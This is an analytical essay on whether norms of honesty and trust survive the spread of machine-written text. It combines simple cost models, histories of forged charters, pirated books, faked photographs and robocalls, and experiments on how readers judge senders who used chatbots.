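Suppose a seller can gain $10 by lying about a product. Buyers trace 20 percent of these lies to him, and each traced lie costs him $100 in refunds and lost business. The expected cost of a lie is $20, so he tells the truth. Then sellers begin to say "the AI wrote it," and buyers accept that excuse for 60 percent of traced lies. He now pays for only 8 percent of his lies, so the expected cost falls to $8 and lying becomes profitable. If a marketplace refuses the excuse, the expected cost returns to $20.

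In general, lying pays when

g > t(1 − e)c

where g is the gain from the lie, t is the chance that someone traces it, e is the chance that the excuse works, and c is the cost of being caught without one. With these figures, the excuse has to work in more than half of traced cases before lying pays. Better tracing could make up for it, since tracing 30 percent of lies would bring the expected cost back up to $12. But machine text can also make tracing harder. If one person runs dozens of accounts and buyers trace only 9 percent of the lies, the expected cost is $9 and lying pays even without an excuse.

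The calculation assumes that a successful excuse clears the seller completely, which is doubtful. A seller who blames AI for a false claim admits that he did not check it. If buyers who accept the excuse still make him pay $17 for carelessness, the expected cost of lying rises to just over $10 and lying is no longer profitable. Buyers can therefore accept the excuse and still deter lying, as long as they treat it as an admission of a smaller fault.

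The same figures can support the view that norms will weaken or the view that they will hold, depending on how people respond when someone blames the software. That response is itself a social norm, and the amount of machine text does not determine it. For example, a newspaper could publish only AI drafts and still refuse to let its editors blame the software.

The example also shows how signed speech could become more valuable. Suppose one in a hundred of an honest seller's claims is false by mistake. On the marketplace that refuses excuses, he can expect to pay 20 cents per claim, while a liar can expect to pay $20 per lie. Spence's theory requires this kind of difference in cost, so buyers can learn something from a seller's choice to trade there. They may then ignore claims made elsewhere, which would take away the liar's $10.

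To estimate these numbers, researchers would need to measure how often people trace false claims, how often the excuse succeeds, and what penalty remains when it does. Tracing is hard to measure because nobody has a list of undetected false claims, but an auditor could check a random sample of claims and count how many of the false ones had already drawn a complaint. Researchers cannot infer how common the excuse is from the low rates of disclosure, because astronomers and reporters who don't mention AI when they publish might still blame it later if someone found a mistake.

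### When human and machine text are mixed

Suppose that 90 percent of the claims people write online are true and that machines write half of all claims. If 70 percent of machine claims are true, overall accuracy falls to 80 percent. If 95 percent are, it rises to 92.5 percent. In general,

A = h − s(h − m)

where A is overall accuracy, h is the accuracy of human claims, m is the accuracy of machine claims, and s is the machines' share. Here volume does matter, but only in combination with the difference in accuracy. If machines were exactly as accurate as people, no amount of machine text would change the average.

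A small change in accuracy can change whether a sensible reader checks what she reads. Suppose a homeowner looks up how to repair a boiler, where bad advice would cost her $150 and checking it with a plumber costs $20. If 90 percent of the advice is accurate, her expected loss from not checking is $15, so she trusts what she reads. At 80 percent the expected loss is $30, so she checks everything, including advice from people who are as reliable as ever. If accuracy then rises to 92.5 percent, the expected loss falls to about $11 and she stops checking.

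Each of the four views fits some version of this example. If machines are less accurate and she cannot tell their text from human writing, her default trust in both falls, as the weakening view predicts, though a fall in trust alone does not mean the norm has changed. If she can tell the two apart, she will check only machine text, which fits the separate-rules view. If machines are more accurate than people, she has reason to judge advice by its record and ignore who wrote it. If she relies on a manufacturer that checks its own website, the average accuracy of the rest of the web does not affect her, and the old norm holds.

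Evidence on the accuracy of machine text is mixed. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that a detector attributed to AI and 100 that it attributed to people. They found at least one fabricated or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. AI wrote about 5 percent of their collection outright. If those error rates hold across the collection, and articles that mix human and AI writing are as reliable as human ones, AI lowers the share of articles without such claims only from 95 percent to about 93 percent. If AI wrote half of all articles, the share would fall to 77 percent.

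Dolezal and colleagues looked for a similar effect across the web and found that months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher rate of false claims. However, their 50 fact-checkers checked five articles each, which is at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. Both studies also cover text from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure for machine accuracy is probably the most outdated one in the example.

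The average also doesn't show how far a reader can trust agreement between sources. If two people write about boilers independently and each is wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong about the same point at most once in a hundred. If two websites copy their answer from the same model, and the model is wrong three times in ten, both will be wrong thirty times in a hundred. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were about a third more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were. They didn't measure shared mistakes, but the finding suggests that agreement between websites is becoming weaker evidence that they are right.

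People also don't read the web at random. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text appears on 12 percent of pages on the sites most central to the web's network of links, compared with 28 percent on the least central. Graphite suspects that AI articles attract less traffic than human ones, though it did not measure this. To produce a useful estimate, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of people and current models on the same topics and weight the results by what people read. They would also have to test whether readers can tell the two kinds of text apart, since that determines whether errors by machines lower trust in people.

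## What happened to trust after earlier media

Machine text has been common for only a few years, too short a time to see where people's expectations will settle. Earlier media have a longer record. Charters, printed books, scientific letters, photographs and automated phone calls all made people ask how far they could rely on claims that had become easy to produce or hard to check. For each, it helps to ask what became easier to produce, which expectation people began to doubt, what restored their confidence, who enforced the remedy and how long it took.

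### Charters and seals

In eleventh-century England, people who disagreed about who held a piece of land usually asked neighborhood elders what they remembered. Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (2013, first published in 1979) describes how documents took over this role between the Norman Conquest in 1066 and Edward I's death in 1307. About 2,000 charters (records of grants of land or rights) and writs (written orders) survive from the whole Anglo-Saxon period, compared with tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters in that century for smallholders and serfs alone. The king's writing office used about three and a half pounds of sealing wax a week in the 1220s and over 30 pounds by the 1260s, according to the University of Oregon's *The Emergence of "Extensive Rule" in England*.

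Neighbors could question an elder who claimed to remember a grant, but a written grant might leave them no one to question, since the person who made it could be long dead. Forgery spread along with written documents. In Scottish Financial News' *And finally… fake friars*, the historian Levi Roach says that forging was relatively rare before the tenth century and "rife" by the twelfth. Mason (1988), in an appendix to *Westminster Abbey Charters*, lists 33 documents in the name of King Edward the Confessor that show signs of work done after his death, though scholars often disagree about which are outright forgeries.

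Historians also disagree about what the forgers thought they were doing. Clanchy holds that many were monks at ancient abbeys who needed to prove old rights to new Norman rulers, and who wrote the documents they believed should have existed. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* accepts this for the great abbeys but not for smaller and newer houses, which often forged to win current disputes. Breamore Priory, founded only in the 1130s, wanted a church whose owner had apparently promised it to the priory and then given it to Reading Abbey. Breamore's canons forged a charter from Henry I and used it to obtain a genuine one from Henry II, whose clerks copied much of the forgery but left out a suspicious clause about future gifts. Reading may have doctored a charter in reply. In 1164 Henry II asked the abbot of Reading to let Breamore have the church in return for five pounds of incense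 a year.

Laymen seem to have forged documents as well. After the prior of Buckland killed his steward, the priory's founder apparently replaced his original grant with a false one to stop the king from confiscating the land. The essay concludes that forgery was probably a common and accepted tactic. People still complained when a rival used it. O'Brien (1995), in *Forgery and the Literacy of the Early Common Law*, cites a chronicler from York who accused the monks of Canterbury of forging a royal charter and sending copies to other churches for their archives.

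The remedies tied documents to people who could vouch for them. In Edward the Confessor's reign only the king is known to have had a seal for authenticating documents, but by Edward I's reign a statute required even serfs to have one. *The Signature in Law* describes several other methods. Scribes listed the witnesses to a grant. They also wrote agreements twice on one sheet, put a word such as CHIROGRAPHUM between the two copies and cut through it in a wavy line, so that each party's half had to fit the other. A statute of 1285 had merchants' debts recorded in the handwriting of a clerk the parties knew. Deeds did not usually carry signatures until the sixteenth century, according to the University of Nottingham.

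Forgers could imitate seals, and Westminster's monks had false seal dies in the names of several kings. The Crown therefore punished people who copied its seal. *Counterfeiters, Forgers and Felons in English Courts, 1200-1400* (2023) describes how a jury convicted Walter of Barton, a former clerk in the royal courts, of this crime in 1288. He went to the Tower of London because forging the king's seal was treason as well as a felony.

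Edward I's lawyers demanded more specific documents than most landholders could produce. They argued in many cases that a lord could keep a privilege only if a charter specifically granted it. Few charters were that specific, so the argument threatened nearly all the great lords. In the 1290s the king had to accept that someone could also hold a right from "time out of mind." The new standard of proof had put honest holders at risk because their families had acquired their rights before anyone expected them to keep such documents.

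### Pirated books and reliable editions

Printing made books cheap to copy and let a bookseller copy a rival's book as easily as his own. A reader in 1600 might have had no trouble finding a book under a famous name, but he could not easily tell whether that person had written or approved the text.

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the press itself did much to make texts reliable. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a text, whereas printed copies were much more alike. Authors could therefore publish corrections that applied to a whole edition, and later scholars could build on a shared text. Eisenstein calls typographical fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning" (quoted on the website A Working Library).

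Adrian Johns replied to Elizabeth Eisenstein in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that people had to make print reliable. According to Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book*, Johns describes "piratical" practices ranging from reprinting and abridgment to plagiarism and libel. History News Network gives one of his examples, a pirate edition of *Hamlet* in which the prince says "To be or not to be, Aye, there's the point." Kirkus Reviews notes that Johns concedes that printing did fix texts to some degree. The *Chronological Bio-bibliography of Elizabeth Eisenstein* records that the two historians debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in February 2002.

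Ten scribes copying a table of a thousand star positions will make different mistakes, so no single list of corrections will fit all ten copies. If a printer gets one position wrong, the same mistake may appear in 500 copies, but the same correction slip will work for all of them. Eisenstein is right that this makes correction much easier. But somebody has to notice the mistake, print the slip and persuade readers to use it. A printer who pirates the book has little reason to do any of that, even though his edition is just as uniform as the author's. The press therefore made reliable editions possible, but Johns better explains why readers could come to trust some of them.

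In England, much of the enforcement came from the Stationers' Company, a London guild of booksellers and printers that received a royal charter in 1557. Its members entered titles in a register to establish who had the right to print them, and the company could search for and seize illegal books. A licensing act of 1662 also required printers to put their names on what they printed. These rules mainly served the Crown, which wanted to find the people behind seditious books, and the booksellers, who wanted to protect their investments. They also gave readers someone to hold responsible.

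The licensing system lapsed in 1695. In 1710, about 150 years after the company's charter, Parliament passed the first copyright statute, which gave authors rights over their own works. *Piracy* (Johns, 2010) traces the idea of intellectual property to fights of this kind. The statute determined who could print a book, but it still did not require the contents to be accurate.

Authors could also suffer from a text that carried their name. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star catalogue without his approval. Flamsteed later got hold of about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their pages. Readers knew the observations were his, but he did not accept responsibility for that edition.

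### A gentleman's word

Scientific readers also could not tell, even from an accurate copy of a report, whether its author had seen what he described. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, took as its motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it." Its members still had to take one another's word for a great deal, because few people owned an air pump and nobody could repeat the passage of a comet. Letters and printed books also brought them reports from people they had never met, and it was much easier to invent an observation and write to London about it than to make an honest one.

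The historian Steven Shapin argues in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that these philosophers borrowed a solution from polite society. English gentlemen trusted one another by default. A gentleman had his own income, so people assumed that nobody could easily pay or order him to lie. He also had a reputation to protect, and calling him a liar could lead to a duel. Servants and tradesmen depended on other people and did not get the same trust. Assistants did much of the work in the chemist Robert Boyle's laboratory, for example, but Boyle vouched for the results.

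Someone without this standing could rely on witnesses who had it. In the 1670s, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, reported seeing tiny animals in water through his microscopes. He sent the Royal Society supporting statements from eight respectable witnesses, several of them clergymen.

Shapin's account resembles Peirce's view of assertion, since a gentleman staked his name on what he reported. But the threat of a duel protected liars as well as honest men, because it made accusations more dangerous without making false claims easier to detect. Philosophers could get around this by questioning an instrument or a method instead of the man who used it, though some false reports probably went unchallenged.

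Other historians think Shapin makes too much of rank. Barbara Shapiro, in *A Culture of Fact* (2000), argues that naturalists took their standards largely from the law courts. English jurors were used to considering how many witnesses agreed, whether they had been in a position to see, and whether they had the skill to understand what they saw. Social standing was one consideration among several. If Shapiro is right, the later decline of gentlemanly honor removed only part of what had supported scientific testimony.

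Institutions gradually took over much of the vouching. A passage from Johns's *The Nature of the Book*, reproduced in kfitz's *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, describes how writers banded together to protect their credibility. A group could license its own books to distinguish them from unreliable ones, or start a learned periodical whose rules limited what printers and booksellers could do. The Royal Society's secretary started such a periodical in 1665. Universities later certified researchers, and journals sent papers to referees, a practice that became standard only in the twentieth century. This change has no clear end date, because scientists still rely on the honesty of colleagues whose experiments nobody repeats.

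### Retouched photographs

Photographers altered their pictures from the beginning. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historians Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher, explains that photographers in the 1840s had trouble capturing the land and the sky in one exposure, so many combined two negatives. Some used the same sky in many pictures. By the 1850s exhibitions included retouched photographs, though photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out.

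In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which a ghost seemed to stand beside the sitter. He made them by exposing the same plate more than once. New York prosecuted him for fraud in 1869, but the court let him go for lack of proof. The *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It worried about the effect of such pictures on private reputations and on the work of future historians.

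Newspapers openly altered photographs for decades. Until the 1880s, illustrated papers printed most photographs as hand-drawn copies, many of them embellished. Printers then found a way to reproduce photographs directly, but they kept altering them. Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that all photographs were altered in some way before they appeared in a newspaper. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine said, "Everybody 'fakes.'" That year, film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War. As late as 1902, a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking."

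The rule changed first for written news. In the 1880s reporters commonly invented details to add color, and "fake" was a neutral name for the technique. By the late 1890s journalists were presenting themselves as professionals who reported facts, and using "fake" as an accusation. News photographers followed, citing the camera's objectivity and their own commitment to the truth, and condemning colleagues who manipulated pictures. Change came slowly, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing composite pictures of scandals in the 1920s and 1930s. But by the end of the 1930s a news photographer who did what Horgan had described would have been breaking a rule of the profession.

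This is the clearest of the five cases in which people changed what they expected of those who make claims. They came to expect more, at a time when altering a photograph was already easy and common. Editors and photographers enforced the rule because they had a professional identity to protect and could sell something their less careful rivals could not. They did not enforce it on art, satire or propaganda, where manipulation continued.

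The rule against faking also covered only deliberate changes. Until the 1980s, manufacturers calibrated photographic film for white skin, and darker-skinned people's faces were often lost in shadow. A photographer could follow the rule and still publish a misleading picture, because the distortion came from the design of the film.

Courts found a way to use photographs long before newspapers settled on their rule. American judges in the nineteenth century generally treated a photograph like a map or a drawing. A witness who had seen the scene had to swear that the picture showed it accurately, and the other side could question them. Courts later also admitted pictures from unattended cameras, such as those in banks, if a witness could explain how the system worked and why it was reliable.

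Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky argue in *Deepest Fakes* (2026) that courts can handle AI fakes much as they handled earlier media. They argue that even if fakes cost nothing to make and no expert or program could tell them from genuine recordings, courts would face the same challenge that testimony, paintings and photographs posed a century ago, since witnesses have always been able to lie. In their view, the safeguard is a process in which each side attacks the other's evidence and jurors hear about the circumstances in which a recording was made.

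Their argument is persuasive about courts, which can compel people to appear, put them under oath and examine one picture at length. Someone scrolling through a news feed can do none of this. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. Reporters could refute the claim because thousands of people had been there, but many claims on a news feed concern events with few or no witnesses.

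### Calls from unknown numbers

In the 2010s, internet calling and automatic dialers made it very cheap to play a recorded message to millions of people. Callers could also display a false number. Hiya, which sells spam protection, estimated that Americans received 26.3 billion automated calls in 2018, up from 18 billion a year earlier (Shenandoah Country Q102, *Most People Don't Answer the Phone Anymore*, 2019).

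In a July 2020 survey of 10,211 American adults, only 19 percent said they generally answered cellphone calls from unknown numbers (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 2020). Another 67 percent let the phone ring but checked for a voicemail, and 14 percent ignored any voicemail too. In an undated YouGov survey, 13 percent of Americans said they often answered such calls, compared with 32 percent of Indians. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 19 and 13 percent does not show a decline among Americans.

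The Pew Research Center says it is unclear why people don't answer calls from unknown numbers. Some may have blocked unknown callers, and others may screen calls because of their work or daily routine. The survey also has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show whether automated calls ended a habit of answering the phone. Fear of fraud is plausibly part of the explanation, since 49 percent of adults thought that people often pretend to be someone else to steal personal information, and 42 percent thought this sometimes happens.

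An example with invented numbers shows why so many people rely on voicemail. Suppose a woman loses $10 when she misses an important call and 50 cents' worth of time when she answers an unwanted one. She should answer unknown numbers if more than one call in 21 is important. If important callers leave a message, ignoring them causes only a short delay, which costs her perhaps $1, so she should answer only if more than one call in three is important. She can stop answering and still think callers owe her as much honesty as before.

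Her habit does make things harder for honest callers. In 2020, some American health officials struggled to reach people who had been exposed to COVID-19. People who ignored both calls and voicemails were also less likely to say they would cooperate fully with such officials.

American law had restricted recorded calls since 1991, so regulators mainly needed a way to find out who was calling. They chose STIR/SHAKEN, which TMCnet's *Majority of the Public Do Not Answer Unknown Calls* describes as a defense against false caller numbers. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident the company is that the caller has the right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring the system, and large phone companies had to use it on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021.

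The system authenticates a number but does not test whether the caller is honest, so a swindler can pass the check by renting a number. It also depends on phone companies to vouch truthfully for the calls they carry. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls showed a number that belonged to somebody else, but Lingo Telecom had given them the highest level of attestation. Investigators could trace the calls, but only after voters had heard them. Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case. Regulators fined the political consultant who had arranged the calls, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

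### Whose behavior changed

The table sets out the five cases. The dates mark convenient points in long developments.

| Medium | What became cheap | Expectation under strain | Main repair | Who enforced it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charters | Written records of rights | That someone can vouch for a claim to land | Seals, witness lists, matching copies, known clerks | Courts and the Crown | About 240 years, 1066–1307 |
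| Printed books | Copies of a text | That a text is what its author wrote | Registers, named printers, copyright | The booksellers' guild, then courts | About 150 years, 1557–1710 |
| Scientific reports | Sending claims to distant strangers | That the writer saw what he describes | Honor, then societies, journals and referees | Gentlemen, then institutions | From the 1660s, with no clear end |
| News photographs | Altered pictures | That a news picture shows what happened | A professional rule against faking | Editors and photographers | About 90 years, 1840s–1930s |
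| Automated calls | Calls and false numbers | That the caller is who he seems to be | Voicemail, blocking, signed numbers | Recipients, phone companies, regulators | A technical rule within a few years, with the problem still unsolved |

Only the rule for news photographs clearly changed what people expected of speakers. Printing created new duties for printers and booksellers, such as putting their names on books, but authors were still expected not to lie. The charter case mostly changed the means of authentication. A landholder was supposed to tell the truth about his title in both 1066 and 1307, but by 1307 he usually had to produce a document as well. In science, people changed their minds about who deserved trust by default. With phone calls, recipients' habits and the means of authentication changed, but the rule against fraud stayed the same.

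These cases give some support to the view that the norms will hold. A rule against forgery can last a long time even when forgery is easy, and people who depend on a medium often build institutions to make it reliable. The phone case also fits that view's prediction that people will by default trust unidentified senders less but continue to trust known ones, although the surveys asked only about unknown numbers. None of these histories reports that people came to expect less honesty of one another in general. But most of the researchers were not looking for such a change, and for the earliest cases, such as thirteenth-century villages, there are no surveys of whether people still believed their neighbors.

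Art photography and news photography also show that separate rules can last. A gallery can show a composite picture that would end a news photographer's career. Viewers can apply the right rule because they usually know whether they are in a gallery or reading a newspaper. Machine text and human text appear in the same inbox, so readers can't rely on the setting to know which rule to apply.

The repairs in the table seem to get faster, but that depends heavily on where each count begins and ends, so the times are not a forecast. For example, the photography case shrinks from 90 years to about 40 if it begins with the editor who said in 1898 that everybody faked. How fast a medium spreads also matters. Charters took more than two centuries to pass from kings and monasteries to serfs, so courts could develop their methods along the way. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text reached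 about a quarter of web pages less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Institutions that need decades to settle on a rule may not have one for machine text before the technology changes again.

### What is new about machine text

A charter, a book or a photograph could not answer questions, so people with doubts questioned somebody connected with it, such as a witness to the grant or a person who had seen the scene. Machine text can come with a system that answers questions at any length. Someone who suspects that a call is recorded can interrupt and notice that the recording carries on, but a caller powered by a language model will respond. Questioning is therefore less useful for testing whether anyone vouches for a message, because a fluent answer no longer shows that a person with knowledge gave it.

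Earlier mass media also sent everyone the same thing. An astronomer who found a mistake in a printed table could warn all the other owners, and a reader who recognized a faked news picture could expose it publicly. A language model can write a different message for each recipient. If it gives a homeowner bad advice about her boiler, nobody else may see that answer, and no list of corrections will reach her. Eisenstein's case for print rested on many people having nearly the same text. Private conversations with a chatbot lack that advantage, unless the company that runs it keeps records and checks them for errors.

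The earlier fakes also had makers, whom courts, guilds or editors could in principle find and punish. People forged Breamore's charter, botched *Hamlet*'s best-known line and pasted together the *Graphic*'s pictures. A language model may produce a false sentence that nobody wrote, chose or even read before it reached a reader. This is the most serious difference, though the history of printing makes it look smaller. English law held printers responsible for books they had not written, because they had circulated the books and could be found. A government can similarly hold responsible the company that runs a model or the person who sends its output.

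Some of the ways people restored trust in earlier media apply to machine-written text better than others. Known clerks, named printers, newspapers with a reputation and signed phone numbers let people judge a message by the channel it came through. These can work whether a person or a machine wrote the message, provided that someone runs the channel honestly. Questioning the source, or having many readers compare the same text, is harder with machine-written text. Private chats with a machine are as hard to police as messages from strangers, since no employer or newspaper checks what the reader receives.

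### The media that lost

These cases also make trust look more likely to recover than it is. People write histories of how charters, books and photographs became trustworthy because people still use documents, books and photographs. Forms of vouching that never regained trust get less attention and are missing from this sample.

As people came to trust writing, some older kinds of evidence lost their standing. Before charters were common, English people used objects to prove a grant. When Earl Warenne made a gift to Lewes Priory in 1147, a bishop cut hair from the earl's head and his brother's for the priory to keep as evidence. Other donors handed over a knife. Judges began to refuse such objects under Henry II, who came to the throne in 1154, although people could still produce them as supporting evidence. By the end of the thirteenth century, royal lawyers were also arguing that elders'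 memories counted for nothing without a document. Clanchy's history, usually told as the story of how people came to trust writing, also shows spoken testimony losing much of its force in disputes about land. People may now be losing trust in calls from unknown numbers too.

Writing could become common without gaining the authority it had gained in England. *The Signature in Law* cites Iris Agmon's study of a court in Jaffa between 1865 and 1890. The court's clerks used many documents, but in its legal tradition spoken testimony was generally considered more reliable than written texts. When the clerks copied a document into the court's records, they imitated even the shape of the signatures and seals, apparently to preserve a trace of what somebody had once said aloud in front of a judge.

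A medium can do lasting damage before people learn to manage it. After the defeat of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold a series of pictures that showed the rebels' crimes, with dates and the names of those present. He had posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and pasted the figures onto photographs of the streets. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. In the 1930s, when newspapers were finally giving up such methods, a historian still took them for real photographs of staged scenes rather than composites.

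## Whether people still assume a human stands behind a message

In experiments from 2024 and 2025, readers assumed that the sender had written a message, with almost no suspicion that a chatbot had. They thought much less of a sender when they knew the sender had used one. By contrast, after years of automated calls, many Americans ignore phone numbers they don't recognize.

Most of the experiments concern who wrote a message rather than who is responsible for it. They measure opinions of the sender when nothing in the message has turned out to be false, so they provide more evidence about whether people think the sender is sincere than about whether people hold the sender responsible for what the message says.

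### When nobody mentions AI

The most detailed evidence comes from two online experiments by Zhu and Molnar, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. For the first, in November 2024, they analyzed answers from 647 American adults. Each participant imagined getting one of four emails from someone named Alex: a thank-you message from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, and the researchers had edited them only slightly.

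Zhu and Molnar told one group that Alex had written the whole email without a chatbot, and a second group that a chatbot had generated all of it and Alex had changed nothing. They told a third group only that either might be true. The fourth group read nothing about AI before judging Alex, which is how most people read their email. Everyone rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, on which zero is roughly the average across all participants.

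| What participants knew | Average score for Alex | Difference from the first row, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 | |
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 | 0.07 higher, not significant |
| Alex or a chatbot might have written it | 0.13 | 0.43 lower |
| A chatbot wrote the email | −0.94 | 1.69 lower |

The disclosure penalty, shown in the last row, is very large at 1.69 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the average score for Alex as a writer was higher than about 95 percent of the scores for Alex as a chatbot user. One participant in the chatbot group called Alex "lazy and insincere." But the ten ratings were so closely correlated that they can't show whether people objected to insincerity in particular. A reader annoyed by the chatbot may have marked Alex down on everything.

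Participants who read nothing about authorship thought as well of Alex as those who were told that Alex had written the email. Given the margin of error, the average rating from those told that Alex wrote it could be at most 0.08 points higher, while the full penalty for using AI was 1.33 points. Zhu and Molnar's formula for judging a sender who may have used AI implies that the participants who read nothing about authorship put the chance that a chatbot wrote the email at no more than about 6 percent, although a chatbot had written every email they read.

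Rearranging the formula gives a figure for the participants who knew that either was possible:

p_AI = (I_H − I_U) / (I_H − I_AI)

Zhu and Molnar calculate a probability of 19.4 percent from the average scores. It ranges from 14.3 percent for the cover letter to 23.8 percent for the nanny's application.

Seven months later they repeated the experiment with 654 other Americans and new messages, including a social media post about an internship, text messages apologizing for a canceled dinner, and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. This time participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's true feelings. The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy accounted for the whole penalty. Accurately reflecting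 one's feelings is close to sincerity, so this is better evidence that readers were penalizing a lack of sincerity than the ratings of the ten traits were.

People who wrote with AI themselves were no more suspicious than others. In an essay for The Conversation, Molnar reports that participants who used AI at least every other day penalized AI use slightly less when they knew about it. When they knew nothing about the author, they formed essentially the same impressions as people who never used AI. Participants in the first experiment knew that many people wrote with chatbots, but they did not apply that knowledge to the email they read. In the previous two weeks, 46 percent of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else. On average, they guessed that 42 percent of Americans and 34 percent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done this.

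One likely reason is that the possibility did not occur to them. Molnar found something similar in 2021, when participants judged a person who visited a crowded bar during the COVID-19 pandemic. Unless the researchers brought up vaccination, participants rated the visit as no riskier than when they knew the person was vaccinated.

Another possible reason is that readers want to avoid accusing an honest sender. A man who wrongly doubts that his friend wrote her thank-you note may damage the friendship, but he loses very little if he wrongly believes she wrote it. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, he should give her the benefit of the doubt unless he is more than 91 percent sure a chatbot wrote the note. Zhu and Molnar acknowledge that participants may have reasoned this way. If they did, the figure of 19.4 percent partly reflects their charity, and they may have thought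 AI authorship more likely than that.

Zhu and Molnar conclude that readers judged senders too generously even after learning that AI might be involved. The fact that 46 percent of participants had recently used a chatbot for a message does not establish this, because they may have used one for only a small share of their messages. On average, participants had done so on 2.25 of the previous 14 days. Someone who sent ten messages a day and got help with one on each of those days would have had help with less than 2 percent of their messages. The share is probably much higher for cover letters than for short replies, but Alex's chatbot wrote the entire email, which is rarer than help with editing. For emails like these in 2024, 19.4 percent may have been too low or too high. A reader who never considers that AI might be involved is certainly underestimating the chance, though perhaps not by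 much.

Both experiments were also run when machine text was less common than it is now. The messages were hypothetical, and participants had nothing to lose by taking them at face value. A landlord deciding whether to believe an applicant's letter might read more carefully. Molnar told Dolan that the next step is to test whether people become more suspicious when the stakes are high, or after a bad experience of their own.

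### What senders lose when readers find out

The researchers in these experiments told participants about the chatbot. In everyday life, a reader might learn about it from the sender or from someone else, and the source seems to matter. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies, they found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, but that trust fell most when someone else exposed it.

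This gives senders a reason to keep quiet. Let d be the trust that a sender loses by disclosing, x the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and q the chance of exposure. She does better by saying nothing if

q < d / x

If a writer loses 10 points of trust by disclosing that she used AI and 16 by being found out, she can expect to lose less by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 62.5 percent. The real chance is usually much lower, because readers who know nothing about the author rarely suspect AI. Telling writers that exposure is worse than disclosure will therefore not be enough to increase disclosure. Either disclosing has to lose them less trust or exposure has to become more likely.

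Molnar worries that silence about AI use also gives an unfair advantage to those who use it most. In the first experiment, participants with household incomes over $100,000 had used chatbots to write messages on 2.8 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.9 days for those with incomes below $50,000. Chatbot users' messages may look more thoughtful than those of people who can't or won't use one, and readers will credit the sender for it.

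The penalty depends on how much of the writing the sender left to AI. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study of workplace messages in which about 40 percent of participants thought managers were sincere if AI had done most of the writing, compared with over 80 percent if it had helped only a little. Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, whose 2023 study Zhu and Molnar cite, found that readers thought an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if AI had helped to write it. The effect was weaker if the sender had used AI only to translate or to correct grammar. Readers seem to accept help with wording more easily than help with deciding what to say.

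Companies can lose credibility in the same way. Zhu and Molnar also cite an experiment in which a fictitious company apologized for a data breach. Participants found the same statement less sincere and were less willing to forgive if it had been "generated with the assistance of ChatGPT." The company was equally responsible for the breach and the statement in both versions, so participants evidently wanted more than a responsible party, perhaps a sign that somebody at the company had thought about the apology.

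Even a hint of AI can make a message seem less sincere. Lee describes two experiments that researchers from Shenzhen University and Cardiff Business School published in October 2026. In one, 546 people played an instructor who receives an apology from a student, and in the other, 561 played a teacher who receives a letter of thanks. Most participants were Chinese students aged 18 to 24. The message came with a clear sign that AI had been involved, an ambiguous sign, or none. The clearer the sign, the less sincere the message seemed. The signs accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in the apology's sincerity ratings that was not explained by other factors in the experiment, and about 9 percent for the letter of thanks.

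People may judge a sender more harshly because they wrongly suspect the sender of using a machine. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues showed this risk in a 2023 study of smart replies, the short answers that messaging software suggests. According to Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility*, pairs of participants discussed policy questions, with smart replies available to both people, only one, or neither. People chose a suggested reply for about one message in seven. Conversations with smart replies were more efficient and used more positive language, and participants thought better of their partners. But participants who suspected their partner of using smart replies often judged the partner more harshly. Suspicion may not fully explain these harsher judgments, since someone who already finds a partner cold may be quicker to suspect a machine.

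Senders sometimes feel they have done something wrong even if nobody finds out. New York Tech's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) summarizes research by the marketing professor Colleen Kirk and colleagues, which found that people who present an AI-written emotional message as their own often feel guilty and think less of themselves. Their guilt suggests that people still expect senders to write their own personal messages.

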